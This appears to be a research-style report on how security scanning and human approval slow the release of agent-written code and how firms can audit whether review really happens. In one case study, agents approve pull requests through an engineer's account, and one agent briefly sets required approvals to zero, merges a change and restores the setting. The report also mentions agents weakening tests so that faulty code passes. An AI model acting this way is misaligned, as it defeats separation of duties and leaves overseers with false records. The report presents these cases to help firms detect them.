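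Datadog also measured how many firms use a control that takes very little effort. Many firms build and release software with GitHub Actions, automated jobs that often run code from outside publishers. A firm can pin each job to one exact version, so that an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can't slip in a new version. Among organizations that use GitHub Actions, 71 percent never pin any of these jobs, and only 4 percent pin all those from GitHub's public marketplace. Datadog suggests that some firms don't know the advice and others find it inconvenient. Since so few firms use even this easy control, low adoption of a more demanding one doesn't prove that the extra effort is what stops them.

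Some evidence suggests that teams can release software quickly and keep it secure. In services that firms release daily, the typical third-party package was 172 days behind its latest version, compared with 295 days in services released less than once a month. Better-run teams may both release more often and update packages sooner, so this doesn't show that faster release improves security.

### What surveys add

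Black Duck's *Balancing AI Usage and Risk in 2025* (2025) is the most informative survey of opinions about delay, because it prints its questions and all the answers. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 1,001 software and security professionals in eight countries in July and August 2025. Black Duck sells security testing tools, so it benefits if firms seem to have too little testing or the wrong kind.

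| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| "Which types of application security testing (AST) tools does your organization currently utilize?" | Dependency scanner 34%, static scanner 30%, manual security testing or review 30% |
| What share of projects, branches and repositories is in the testing queue? | 60 percent or less: 62%. More than 80 percent: 10% |
| "Approximately what percentage of security test results are noise?" | More than 20 percent: 95%. More than 40 percent: 57% |
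| "Which statement best describes the relationship between application security testing and software development/delivery?" | Slows it severely 19%, moderately 33%, slightly 29%. Does not slow it 18% |

The tool figures look too low. Each of the ten kinds of tools on the list was named by between 24 and 34 percent of respondents, so many may have named only some of what their firms use. Black Duck's headline result is that 81 percent say testing slows delivery, but more than a third of them chose "slightly," and respondents had no option to say that testing speeds delivery up by preventing later repairs.

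By Black Duck's figures, about 46 percent of respondents whose firms add projects to the testing queue entirely by hand reported a severe slowdown, compared with about 15 percent of those whose firms have fully automated this step. (Black Duck prints 49 percent for the first group, but that appears to be the share whose firms add projects by hand among respondents who reported a severe slowdown.) Automation may reduce the delay, or firms with simpler software may find it easier to automate.

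Newer surveys report similar results, and companies that sell related tools paid for these too. In *The State of AI Powered Software Development*, Black Duck reports on 831 engineers and operations staff whom the research firm UserEvidence surveyed in March 2026. Of these, 51 percent called security testing a bottleneck for AI-written code, and 52 percent said the same of manual review. A Harris Poll survey of 3,266 professionals for GitLab, which sells a development platform, estimated that each person loses seven hours a week to AI-related inefficiencies. That total includes time lost to badly connected tools and compliance work, so it doesn't measure the time taken by security checks alone. Sonar, which sells tools for verifying code, reports in its *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* that AI writes 65 percent of committed code and that 76 percent of developers can't verify it fast enough.

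The usual figure for how many firms release flawed code comes from Checkmarx, another seller of security tools. Palmer (2026), in *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs*, reports that nearly all chief information security officers had felt pressure to suppress or delay security issues, especially near business deadlines. The 75 percent in the headline is a share of firms, so a firm that releases one minor flaw counts as much as one that releases hundreds of serious ones.

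### Having a scanner and letting it block a release

Neither the 15 questions Black Duck asked in 2025 nor Datadog's measurements cover how many firms let a finding block a release. Tencent, a large firm, requires every commit to go through a scanner and accepts the added inspection time, but one example isn't enough to estimate how many firms do the same.

This gap limits what adoption data can show about willingness to pay. Buying a scanner shows that a firm will pay the license fee, but not that it will delay a product because of a finding, which may cost far more. Keeping a blocking check after seeing how many releases it delays would be better evidence, but even then the firm may be meeting a legal duty or a customer's demand.

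The data show even less about agents. Survey answers about delay come from firms where people sort the alarms and fix the code, while an agent's review can take less than two minutes. Firms that resist slow human checks might accept fast automatic ones, or they might drop the automatic checks if agents produce so many changes that people can't keep up with the alarms. Data on which firms own scanners also don't show whether the agent that wrote a change can dismiss the scanner's findings.

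A firm can collect the missing figures from its own release records. For each release, it should record whether a scan ran on that exact version, whether the scan found anything that must block the release under the firm's rules, and whether the release went ahead anyway. If it did, the firm should also record whether the writing agent, another agent or a person cleared the finding. The share of blocking findings that the writing agent cleared shows how often the check failed to separate duties, and the hours that the remaining findings held up releases show the delay the firm accepted.

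## Measuring the delay where people must approve

A rule that a person must approve every change can delay all of them, whereas a blocking security finding delays only one. Agents make the approval delay worse because they write faster, while people still read at about the same speed. Once agents write quickly, the speed of approval limits throughput. Adding approvers also takes longer than adding agents, because a firm has to hire people and wait for them to learn the code.

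The approver in the invented pipeline could handle 3 changes an hour and the agents sent 4.2, so the backlog kept growing. Queues also form when the approver has time to spare on average, because changes arrive in bunches, some take much longer to read than others, and idle time can't be saved for busy periods.

### The waiting-line formula

The simplest model of a waiting line has one approver, who takes changes in the order they arrive. They arrive at random moments, and reading times vary randomly around an average. As long as capacity exceeds arrivals,

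average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

The delay is the time from submission to approval, including the reviewer's reading time. If capacity and arrivals are measured in changes per day, the delay is in days.

Suppose the approver has capacity for 100 changes a day. With 70 arrivals a day, the average time is 1/30 of a day. With 95, it is 1/5 of a day, six times as long, although arrivals are only 36 percent higher. The table converts the times to minutes of an eight-hour day. The last column is arrivals multiplied by average time.

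| Arrivals per day | Average time (minutes) | Changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 | 1 |
| 70 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 90 | 48 | 9 |
| 95 | 96 | 19 |
| 99 | 480 | 99 |

Reading takes 4.8 minutes on average in every row, and the rest is waiting. The wait grows so much because going from 70 arrivals a day to 95 cuts the spare capacity from 30 changes a day to 5. With so little spare capacity, a 96th daily arrival would raise the average total time from 96 minutes to 120.

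The firm still finishes 36 percent more work a day because the approver gets through all 95 changes, but each change arrives 80 minutes later than before. Many firms would accept that tradeoff. If more than 100 changes a day reach the approver, approval limits throughput too, and the queue grows until somebody adds capacity or sends fewer changes.

### What happened when firms adopted agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how approval times changed in real companies. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, and include code submissions, calendars and entries in Jira, a program for managing tasks. The version of November 14, 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes its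 estimates of what followed when firms adopted coding agents:

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues (finished tasks in Jira) | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
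| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Reported bugs per developer | No significant change |

(Total time rose less than the wait or the active review did, which can't happen with simple averages over the same changes. Chen and Stratton presumably estimated each figure separately.)

Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Firms adopted agents at different times, so they could compare changes in firms that had adopted with changes over the same period in firms that had not. This identifies the effect of adoption if both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to adopt agents just before their workload rose.

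Finished work rose much less than submitted work. The ratio of the two estimates implies that firms opened about 19 percent more pull requests for each issue they resolved. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to a bottleneck in review, where more changes need revision and reviewers write more comments. Agents may also split the same work into more pull requests, or produce changes that nobody needed.

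The result for bugs suggests that reviewers caught most of the extra faults that came with the extra code. However, the paper has no data on outages, and a bug appears in Jira only if somebody notices and reports it. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports less favorable data from the vendor Faros AI, the source of the 91 percent rise in review time that Shen and colleagues cite. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98 percent more pull requests than other teams but had 9 percent more bugs. These teams may differ from the rest in many other ways, so Chen and Stratton's comparison over time is better evidence of what adoption causes.

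Anyone quoting Chen and Stratton should give the version, because the figures have changed:

| | Preliminary version | August 4, 2026 | November 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 500 | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers | 100,000 | About 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Lines of code | Not given | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | Not given | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work | No significant rise | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |

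The preliminary figures come from a post by Jellyfish, which supplied the data. The August version used data up to March 2026 and ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in resolved issues, a limit just below the November estimate. Five more months of data, with stronger agents, may explain the difference, though the set of firms also changed.

### Why waits rose less than the formula predicts

Pull requests rose 35.7 percent in these firms, which is the same increase as from 70 to 95 in the invented example. The formula multiplied the average time by six, but in the firms it rose by only 56 percent. Any one of the following corrections to the example would be enough to produce the smaller rise:

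| What the example assumed | What would give a 56 percent rise |
|---|---|
| The approver was using 70% of capacity beforehand | Using 50% |
| Capacity stayed at 100 changes a day | Rising to 114 |
| All delay came from reading and the line | About two hours of other delay per change, such as meetings and time zones |

Each of these is probably true to some extent. Firms moved labor from coding to review, so review capacity did not stay fixed. Pull requests also wait overnight and through meetings, and that part of the delay doesn't depend on how long the queue is.

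Most teams also have more than one reviewer. If five people share the line and each can handle 20 changes a day, the average time rises 3.6 times under the standard formula for several reviewers, compared with six times for one person who can handle 100. However, Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. A firm with many reviewers may therefore have many short lines, each with only one or two people who can clear it. Splitting the example's capacity and arrivals into two equal lines would double the average time, because a reviewer with nothing to do could no longer help a busy one.

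Congestion alone would lengthen the wait but not the review itself. In the example, the wait before reading grows from about 11 minutes to 91, while the reading still takes 4.8 minutes. In the firms, the wait and the active review grew by almost the same percentage, so the changes themselves must have become slower to review.

If review labor rose 43.4 percent and pull requests 35.7 percent, labor per pull request rose only about 6 percent, far less than the 58.5 percent increase in active review time. Most of the extra time was probably spent waiting for the author to revise the change or for the reviewer to come back to it. Better first drafts would have saved that time, but faster reading would not have.

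Longer approval times also mean more unfinished work. The number of open pull requests is roughly the arrival rate multiplied by the time each stays open, so it must have grown by about

1.357 × 1.561 = 2.1 times.

More open changes mean more chances for one to conflict with another, and then somebody has to redo work that was finished.

### Projected output to 2031

Chen and Stratton also fit a model of software production to their estimates and use it to simulate the next five years. If review keeps its current pace, output rises 57.8 percent by 2031, or about 10 percent a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4 percent, or about 35 percent a year. By 2031, the firm with faster review produces 2.8 times as much as the firm with slower review.

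The direction of the simulation's result is more useful than its exact numbers, because the five-year projection relies on a borderline estimate of the rise in resolved issues, and nobody knows how quickly review will improve. Both scenarios include review, so the gap between them measures what a firm would gain from reviewing faster without letting more faults through, not the effect of requiring approval. A manager could easily mistake it for the gain from dropping review, and Woodruff expects pressure toward dropping it.

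### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The AI tools they studied were autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and agents that work alone until a task is done. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

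The next table shows output after a developer adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. A release is a version packaged for users.

| Lines of code | Files touched | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A 180 percent rise in commits thus became a 30 percent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, just as spare car bodies are useless without engines. At high values, extra code could make up for a shortage of human effort, but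 at 0.25 it mostly can't.

With an elasticity of 0.25, and human effort held fixed, the model's formula for the next stage's output is

output multiple = (θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where A is the multiple by which code has grown, and θ is how much the stage depends on code. If θ is 0.5 (an invented value), 1 percent more code at first gives about half a percent more output. Twice as much code then gives 21 percent more output, and ten times as much gives 26 percent. Even unlimited code never gives more than that. If the firm doubles both code and human effort, output doubles.

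The estimate is consistent with approval being a bottleneck but doesn't show how much of the drop in gains approval causes. Most of the drop in the table comes before anyone else's approval, between lines of code (17.3 times the old level) and pull requests (2.5 times). Agents write many lines that developers discard or bundle into one large change. The remaining drop, from 2.5 to 1.3 times, covers review by others but also deciding what to build and when to release it. A project that releases once a month and puts twice as many improvements in each release would show no growth in releases.

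The model also assumes that human review is necessary. It counts an agent's work only up to the amount that people have reviewed, so it can't be used to test whether that review is worth having. The data come mainly from public projects, where approval rules differ from those inside firms, and they measure quality only indirectly. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months, and faster approval would not have increased that use.

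### Reviewers who use AI

Giving approvers AI tools is an obvious way to shorten a long approval queue. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied reviewers at a large multinational software company where almost everybody already had such tools. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. This is more than OpenAI's figure of two to five hours for the average developer, but the difference may be because the survey went only to people who had recently commented on a change.

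Among respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56 percent said that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for review, or who often saw comments from it, did not have less trouble keeping up. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16, p = 0.006), which Newman and colleagues note may be because overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help.

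Yet 68 percent of respondents also said that AI had made their reviews faster, and 11 percent said slower. The waiting-line formula shows how both answers can be true. Suppose that AI raises the invented approver's capacity from 100 changes a day to 110, while agents raise arrivals from 70 to 95. Each review is faster, but the average time a change takes to get through doubles from 1/30 of a day to 1/15.

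The missing correlation is weak evidence against AI review because a tool that shortens the review queue for one reviewer also helps colleagues who share that queue. Users and non-users could therefore report the same difficulty even if the tool worked well. The survey also measures how hard people find it to keep up, not how long changes wait. The survey does count against the idea that buying review tools is enough, since 82 percent of respondents had used AI for review and most still found it harder to keep up than before. Similarly, 79.1 percent of the firms Chen and Stratton studied had AI review tools by November, and people still did most of the reviewing.

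Part of the difficulty is that the work has changed. Among respondents whom Newman and colleagues asked to compare, 60 percent said overly large pull requests had become more common, while 13 percent said they had become less common. For authors who could not explain their own changes, the figures were 49 and 26 percent. AI review also creates some work. 28 percent of respondents found its comments hard or slow to verify at least half the time.

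Respondents seemed to value better submissions more than extra reviewers. When asked for the two most helpful strategies they had used or seen, apart from AI review, 27 percent chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26 percent chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Only 11 percent chose assigning more people or hours, although 31 percent had experience of it. These are opinions about what helps rather than measurements, but they fit Chen and Stratton's finding that more changes now need revision, because a change that is right the first time goes through the review queue only once.

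Some companies reduce the load on people by letting agents approve more of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), cited by Newman and colleagues, describes a mid-sized company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The review load also doubled, and AI review largely replaced human review. Meta has automated the review of some low-risk changes.

Other surveys also find that reviewers are struggling to keep up. In a LeadDev survey, 45 percent of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, notes that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

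### Separating the cost of approval from the effect of AI

Chen and Stratton's design can show that adopting agents caused approval times to rise, and Demirer and colleagues' design can show that AI tools raised commits more than releases. Neither study varied the approval rule. The 56 percent is how much longer approval took after firms adopted agents, including the effects of everything the firms did in response, such as moving people into review. The delay caused by requiring approval would be the difference between two firms that use the same agents under different rules. That delay existed before agents arrived, and it could be larger or smaller than the increase.

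A firm can start with the records it already has. For each change, it should note when the change was ready for review, when a reviewer first responded, each time the change went back to the author and returned to the reviewer, and when it was approved and merged. Those times separate waiting for a reviewer from waiting for the author. They don't show how long the reviewer worked, so the firm also needs reviewers to log the minutes they spend on a sample of changes.

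Not all the time spent on revisions should count as delay caused by approval. If the reviewer found a real fault, somebody would have had to fix it anyway, probably later and with more work. The whole delay should count only when the requested change was unnecessary. A second person could roughly estimate how much revision time was unnecessary by judging a sample of the requests without knowing who made them.

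To measure the effect of the rule itself, a firm has to vary it, for example by letting some changes merge once the automated checks pass. Choosing those changes at random gives a misleading answer, because all the changes share one queue and exempting some shortens the wait for the rest. For the approver with 95 arrivals a day, exempting a random 25 cuts the average time for the other 70 from 96 minutes to 16. Comparing the two groups would therefore put the approval delay at 16 minutes, when it was 96 minutes before the trial began.

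Assigning whole teams at random avoids most of this problem, provided the teams have separate approvers. A firm with too few teams can switch the rule on and off for the same team, in periods of a month or more, because a busy approval queue takes weeks to reach its average length. In both designs, the firm should compare accepted changes per week, time to release, human minutes per change and escaped defects. Comparing only time to approval would make the exempt teams look better by definition.

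Approval also protects against abuse, which is too rare to show up in such a trial. A firm that wants to keep that protection throughout may prefer to vary the number of approvers. It could lend one of a team's four reviewers to another project for a randomly chosen month. If waits grow but the team finishes as much work as before, approval is delaying changes without limiting output. If finished work falls by about a quarter, approval is the bottleneck, and the firm can estimate from the drop how much another approver would add.

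## Checking whether review happens or is skipped

Chen and Stratton found that approval took longer after firms adopted agents, but a longer wait doesn't show that anybody read the code. A change can sit in a queue for a day and then be approved in ten seconds, or be merged with no review at all. A firm where this happens often has the delay but little of the protection. An audit of past changes can show how often review is missing, and planted faults can show how often it is only a formality.

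### The audit, step by step

Most of the published evidence comes from public projects on GitHub, but a firm can run the same audit on its own records.

1. Label each change by who wrote it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, did this with fixed rules based on branch names, account names and details of the first commit. Such rules miss some agents. At a London startup that Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes, only 229 of 786 merged pull requests carried an agent's mark. Another 428 came unmarked from the technical lead's account, and agents had opened 330 of the 342 that Manji could check against saved session logs.

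2. Decide who counts as independent. The developer who asked an agent for a change is often the only person who looks at it. The audit should record that developer separately from other reviewers, so that the firm can calculate the results both ways.

3. Separate people's reviews from bots' reviews. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count toward the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, but where it is on, a plain count of approvals includes some that no person gave. Some human comments aren't reviews either. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), 28 percent of people's comments on agents' changes were orders to an agent, such as to fix a failing check.

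4. Compare agents' changes with human-written ones in the same projects. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open lies between projects, even after accounting for the change, the agent and the project's visible features. Without this comparison, a project that rarely reviews anything would seem to be neglecting agents' work in particular.

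### Review of agents' changes in public projects

Agarwal and colleagues applied these steps to 2,860 public projects that had both agent-written and human-written changes, using data up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over 50 percent of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 12 percent, slightly below the share for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14 percent. A few large projects could shift these overall figures, but the share of projects that merged all their agent pull requests unreviewed also fell, from 34 to 13 percent.

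The share of agents' changes that skipped human review varied widely with the kind of change. Among projects that merged some work without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41 percent of refactorings (changes to the structure of code that should not alter what it does) and 25 percent of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8 to 14 percent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip review where they see little risk. Skipping review of tests is questionable, because an agent can make faulty code pass by weakening a test.

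The records also show who took part in each review:

| People who took part | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The share with no human review is higher here than 12 or 14 percent because these averages give every project equal weight and cover the whole period.)

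Whether agents' changes get more independent review than human ones depends on how the audit treats the developer who started the agent. If that developer counts as a reviewer of the agent's work, the independent share is

40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8 = 65.5 percent,

well above the 48.0 percent for human-written changes (18.7 + 29.3). If the developer counts as the author, only the last two rows qualify, and the share is

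4.6 + 20.8 = 25.4 percent,

about half the human figure.

Both definitions are defensible for catching errors. A developer who requested the code but didn't write it may notice a slip, but may not notice that the request was wrong. For preventing abuse, only the definition that gives the lower figure, 25.4 percent, makes sense, because a developer who wants a harmful change can tell the agent to write it and then approve the result. A firm that says it separates duties should therefore report a figure based on that definition. Even the higher figure may overstate how much review happens, since a developer can appear in the discussion just by giving the agent another instruction.

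### Why another study found much less review

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found that 20,621 had no recorded review and 7,625 had reviews only from agents. Together these make up 84 percent, seven times the 12 percent that Agarwal and colleagues found for February 2026. (The paper also gives the share of reviewed pull requests that both people and agents reviewed as 40.34 percent. The count, 4,034 of 12,975, works out to 31.1 percent, which is the figure in the paper's own table. The mistake doesn't affect the 84 percent.)

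The two studies cover different periods. According to Russo, the data Duma and colleagues used date from between December 2024 and July 2025, when the rate in the other study was also above 50 percent. Practice may have changed since then.

But the difference in period can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies differ just as much on human-written pull requests. In projects with both kinds of changes, Duma and colleagues found no human review for 69.2 percent of human-written pull requests, while Agarwal and colleagues put that figure at about 14 percent and found it stable over time. Most of that gap must come from differences in samples and definitions.

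Agarwal and colleagues' rate covers only merged changes, while Duma and colleagues also included changes that projects rejected or left open. Duma and colleagues also treated any change without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had approved it. The rate depends heavily on what counts as review. Russo calculates that 39.7 percent of the same agent pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, but only 24.2 percent received a formal review.

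The measured rate of skipped review also depends on the mix of agents. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) analyzed 29,585 agent pull requests from nearly the same collection, about 70 percent of them from OpenAI's tools. Of the OpenAI pull requests, 76.5 percent went straight to merging without a recorded review stage, whereas 90.3 percent of Copilot's went to review. The projects' own rules probably explain some of this difference, because part of it reversed when Chung and Hassan looked only at projects that used both kinds of tools.

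Nobody has yet applied both sets of definitions to the same data, so this reconciliation is only plausible. The comparisons between agents and people within each study are more reliable than the absolute rates, and the two studies largely agree on those comparisons. Duma and colleagues found no human review for 69.9 percent of agents' changes in the shared projects, almost the same as the 69.2 percent for people's. In both studies, the larger difference was in who reviewed the changes. Among reviewed pull requests, 8 percent of those written by agents were reviewed by people alone, compared with 25 percent of those written by people.

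### Reviewers who see many agent changes

A project can review more of its changes and still review each one less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 36.8 percent of the time in their later reviews, up from 30.1 percent in their earlier ones, and asked for changes less often. From the first tenth of each reviewer's work to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

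The typical time from opening to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think changes spent longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time reading them. Their preferred explanation is habituation, where reviewers who have seen many acceptable changes start approving by reflex.

Improvements in the agents' code could also explain why approvals rose and comments fell, so the two trends are weaker evidence of carelessness than they might seem. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, but they have some evidence against this explanation, since a reviewer's approvals rose with the number of agent changes that person had seen and hardly at all with the date. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But teams with more experience may also give agents more suitable tasks, which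 would produce the same pattern.

By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the drafts were worse. Habituation is a reasonable worry, but comment counts can't establish that it occurs.

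### Changes that only bots reviewed

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 agent pull requests with review comments. Their main comparison uses the pull requests that had comments but no formal approval or request for changes. In that group, projects merged 45.2 percent of those that only bots had reviewed (127 of 281) and 68.4 percent of those that only people had reviewed (804 of 1,176).

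Human review could correlate with acceptance even if it doesn't help changes get accepted, because people tend to comment on changes they want, while a change that nobody wants attracts only the bots that comment automatically. The bots also included security scanners, which usually comment only when they find a possible problem, so the changes they comment on may be worse to begin with. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that correlation isn't causation. A high merge rate also isn't always good, since a reviewer who approved everything would have the highest rate. To find out what human review adds, a project would have to assign it to changes at random and count the faults that reached users.

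Within firms, the evidence on bot review comes mostly from surveys. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, which a seller of AI review sponsored, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote. In the same survey, 82 percent said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, so in many firms the agent's review of its own work must supplement human review, which keeps some separation of duties in place.

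The answers about how people review are more worrying. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Few firms could tell whether this matters, because only 22 percent of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach production, and 24 percent said their organizations track no review metrics.

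### Approvals that agents submit through people's accounts

All these counts assume that an approval from a person's account came from that person. Manji, the technical lead of the startup mentioned above, tested this assumption on the company's records. The company was preparing for a security audit and required approval from someone other than the author. For each merge, Manji checked whether the exact version that went in already had an approval and a passing run of the required tests.

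Excluding routine updates by a dependency bot, all 263 merges into the main branch from October 3 to 16, 2026 met both conditions, so by the usual measure none had skipped review. For 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change was also marked as having been written with an agent's help, although the records showed two people.

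For some of those 71 changes, the agent's approval passed on a decision Manji had made, and for others the agent decided itself, but neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which. The other 192 approvals came from two engineers' accounts, and at least one of those engineers also relied on agents. That engineer's agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked their findings, usually read a good part of the change but not every line, and decided whether to approve it.

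The agents could also switch the rule off. A few days before this period, an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. An auditor who looked only at the current settings would have missed this.

Manji studied their own practice, and a single company with three engineers can't show how common such arrangements are. But any firm whose agents log in as its staff has the same gap in its records. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the protection settings. The company had not yet made these changes when the study ended.

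### Signs of approval without reading

Even if a person pressed the button, the log doesn't show what they read. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review leave the same record. Most approvals in TeamBench's human study came quickly. Several signs can help a firm decide where to look more closely, though none is proof.

**Speed.** Dividing the number of changed lines by the minutes available gives the reading speed that an approval implies. At Manji's company, an engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes. Together they changed 1,325 lines in 56 files, which implies

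1,325 ÷ 10 = about 130 lines a minute.

The approvals came faster than anyone can read unfamiliar code, but the engineer may have read the changes earlier and approved them all at the end. Measurements of review time should therefore start when the engineer first opened each change, if the firm records that. Each approval also came with a written review of 459 to 870 characters, but this is weak evidence that the engineer read the code, because agents can now draft the text.

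The speed calculation should count only the lines that changed since the reviewer's last approval. When an author updates a branch, GitHub can cancel its approval, and the reviewer has to approve again even if the change is the same. One of Manji's engineers said that this took "close to zero effort", which is appropriate when there is nothing new to review.

**Merges within minutes.** In Russo's sample, projects merged 9.6 percent of agents' pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 percent of people's. Some developers will have read the agent's code in their own editor before opening the pull request, which leaves no trace on GitHub. Longer intervals are even weaker evidence that review was skipped. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports a median merge time of 1.2 hours for the agents' performance fixes that projects accepted, which is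 enough time to read most changes.

**Few objections.** If a reviewer objects to fewer changes than are faulty, some faults must be getting through. At most,

share of faulty changes caught = changes the reviewer objects to ÷ faulty changes submitted.

Suppose later testing shows that 20 of 200 submitted changes were faulty, and the reviewer objected to six of the 200. The reviewer caught at most 30 percent of the faulty changes. The count of objections should include those written in the text of an approval. One of Manji's engineers approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

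**Busy periods.** *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research that links time pressure to hasty inspection and to changes that nobody reviews. A firm that only has time to check a sample of approvals should draw more of the sample from the weeks with the longest queues. Yu and colleagues also suggest rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals by one reviewer.

### Planting faults to test reviewers

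The repository studies had no way to identify which changes were faulty, so they couldn't measure how many faults reviewers caught. A firm can measure this by planting faults, just as it can when testing a testing agent. It takes ordinary agent-written changes, adds one known fault to each and sends them through the normal queue. The faults should pass the automated tests, so that only the reviewer can catch them. The system must also refuse to merge any change with a planted fault, even if the reviewer approves it.

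A missed fault doesn't prove that the reviewer didn't read the change, because careful readers miss things too. The firm therefore needs a comparison group of reviewers who get similar faults with plenty of time and instructions to read everything. If reviewers never catch a fault in a change they haven't read, then

share of changes read carefully = catch rate in the queue ÷ catch rate of careful readers.

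If careful readers catch 90 percent of planted faults and reviewers in the normal queue catch 27 of 50, or 54 percent, that suggests the reviewers read about 60 percent of changes carefully. With only 50 faults, the estimate could be anywhere from about 44 to 76 percent, and uncertainty about the 90 percent widens the range further. At 20 minutes per change, reviewers would need about 17 hours to read the 50 planted changes.

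If reviewers get help from an agent, the firm should first run that agent on the planted changes, then report the reviewers' catch rates separately for the faults the agent flags and the faults it misses. If a reviewer catches nearly all of the first kind and almost none of the second, the reviewer is checking the agent's findings rather than the code and adds little protection against faults the agent misses.

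The firm should tell reviewers that it plants faults, but not when. Secret tests could damage trust if staff discover them. The warning may also make reviewers read more carefully. The results would then overstate how well they reviewed in the past, but the improvement might last as long as the firm keeps planting faults.

Some of the planted changes should imitate abuse, for example by sending a copy of every customer's address to an outside server. Real attempts are so rare that planted ones may be the only practical way to measure how often reviewers would notice abuse.

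## Choosing which changes need a second reviewer

An audit may show that reviewers approve most text edits within seconds and almost never object. The firm can then require them to read every edit, or it can stop requiring approval for edits and have reviewers spend the time on riskier changes. The better choice depends on how much reviewing each kind of change slows work and what it prevents.

### When a check pays

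Let p be the chance that a change contains a fault when it reaches the check, and s the chance that the check catches such a fault. Let L be the loss avoided, which is what the fault would cost after release minus what it costs to fix now. If the check costs c and the delay it causes costs D, the check pays when

p × s × L > c + D.

The cost c includes handling false alarms. For a second reviewer, p includes only the faults that the writer, the tests and the first reviewer all missed, and s is the share of those faults that the second reviewer catches. That share may be small if both reviewers are copies of the same model.

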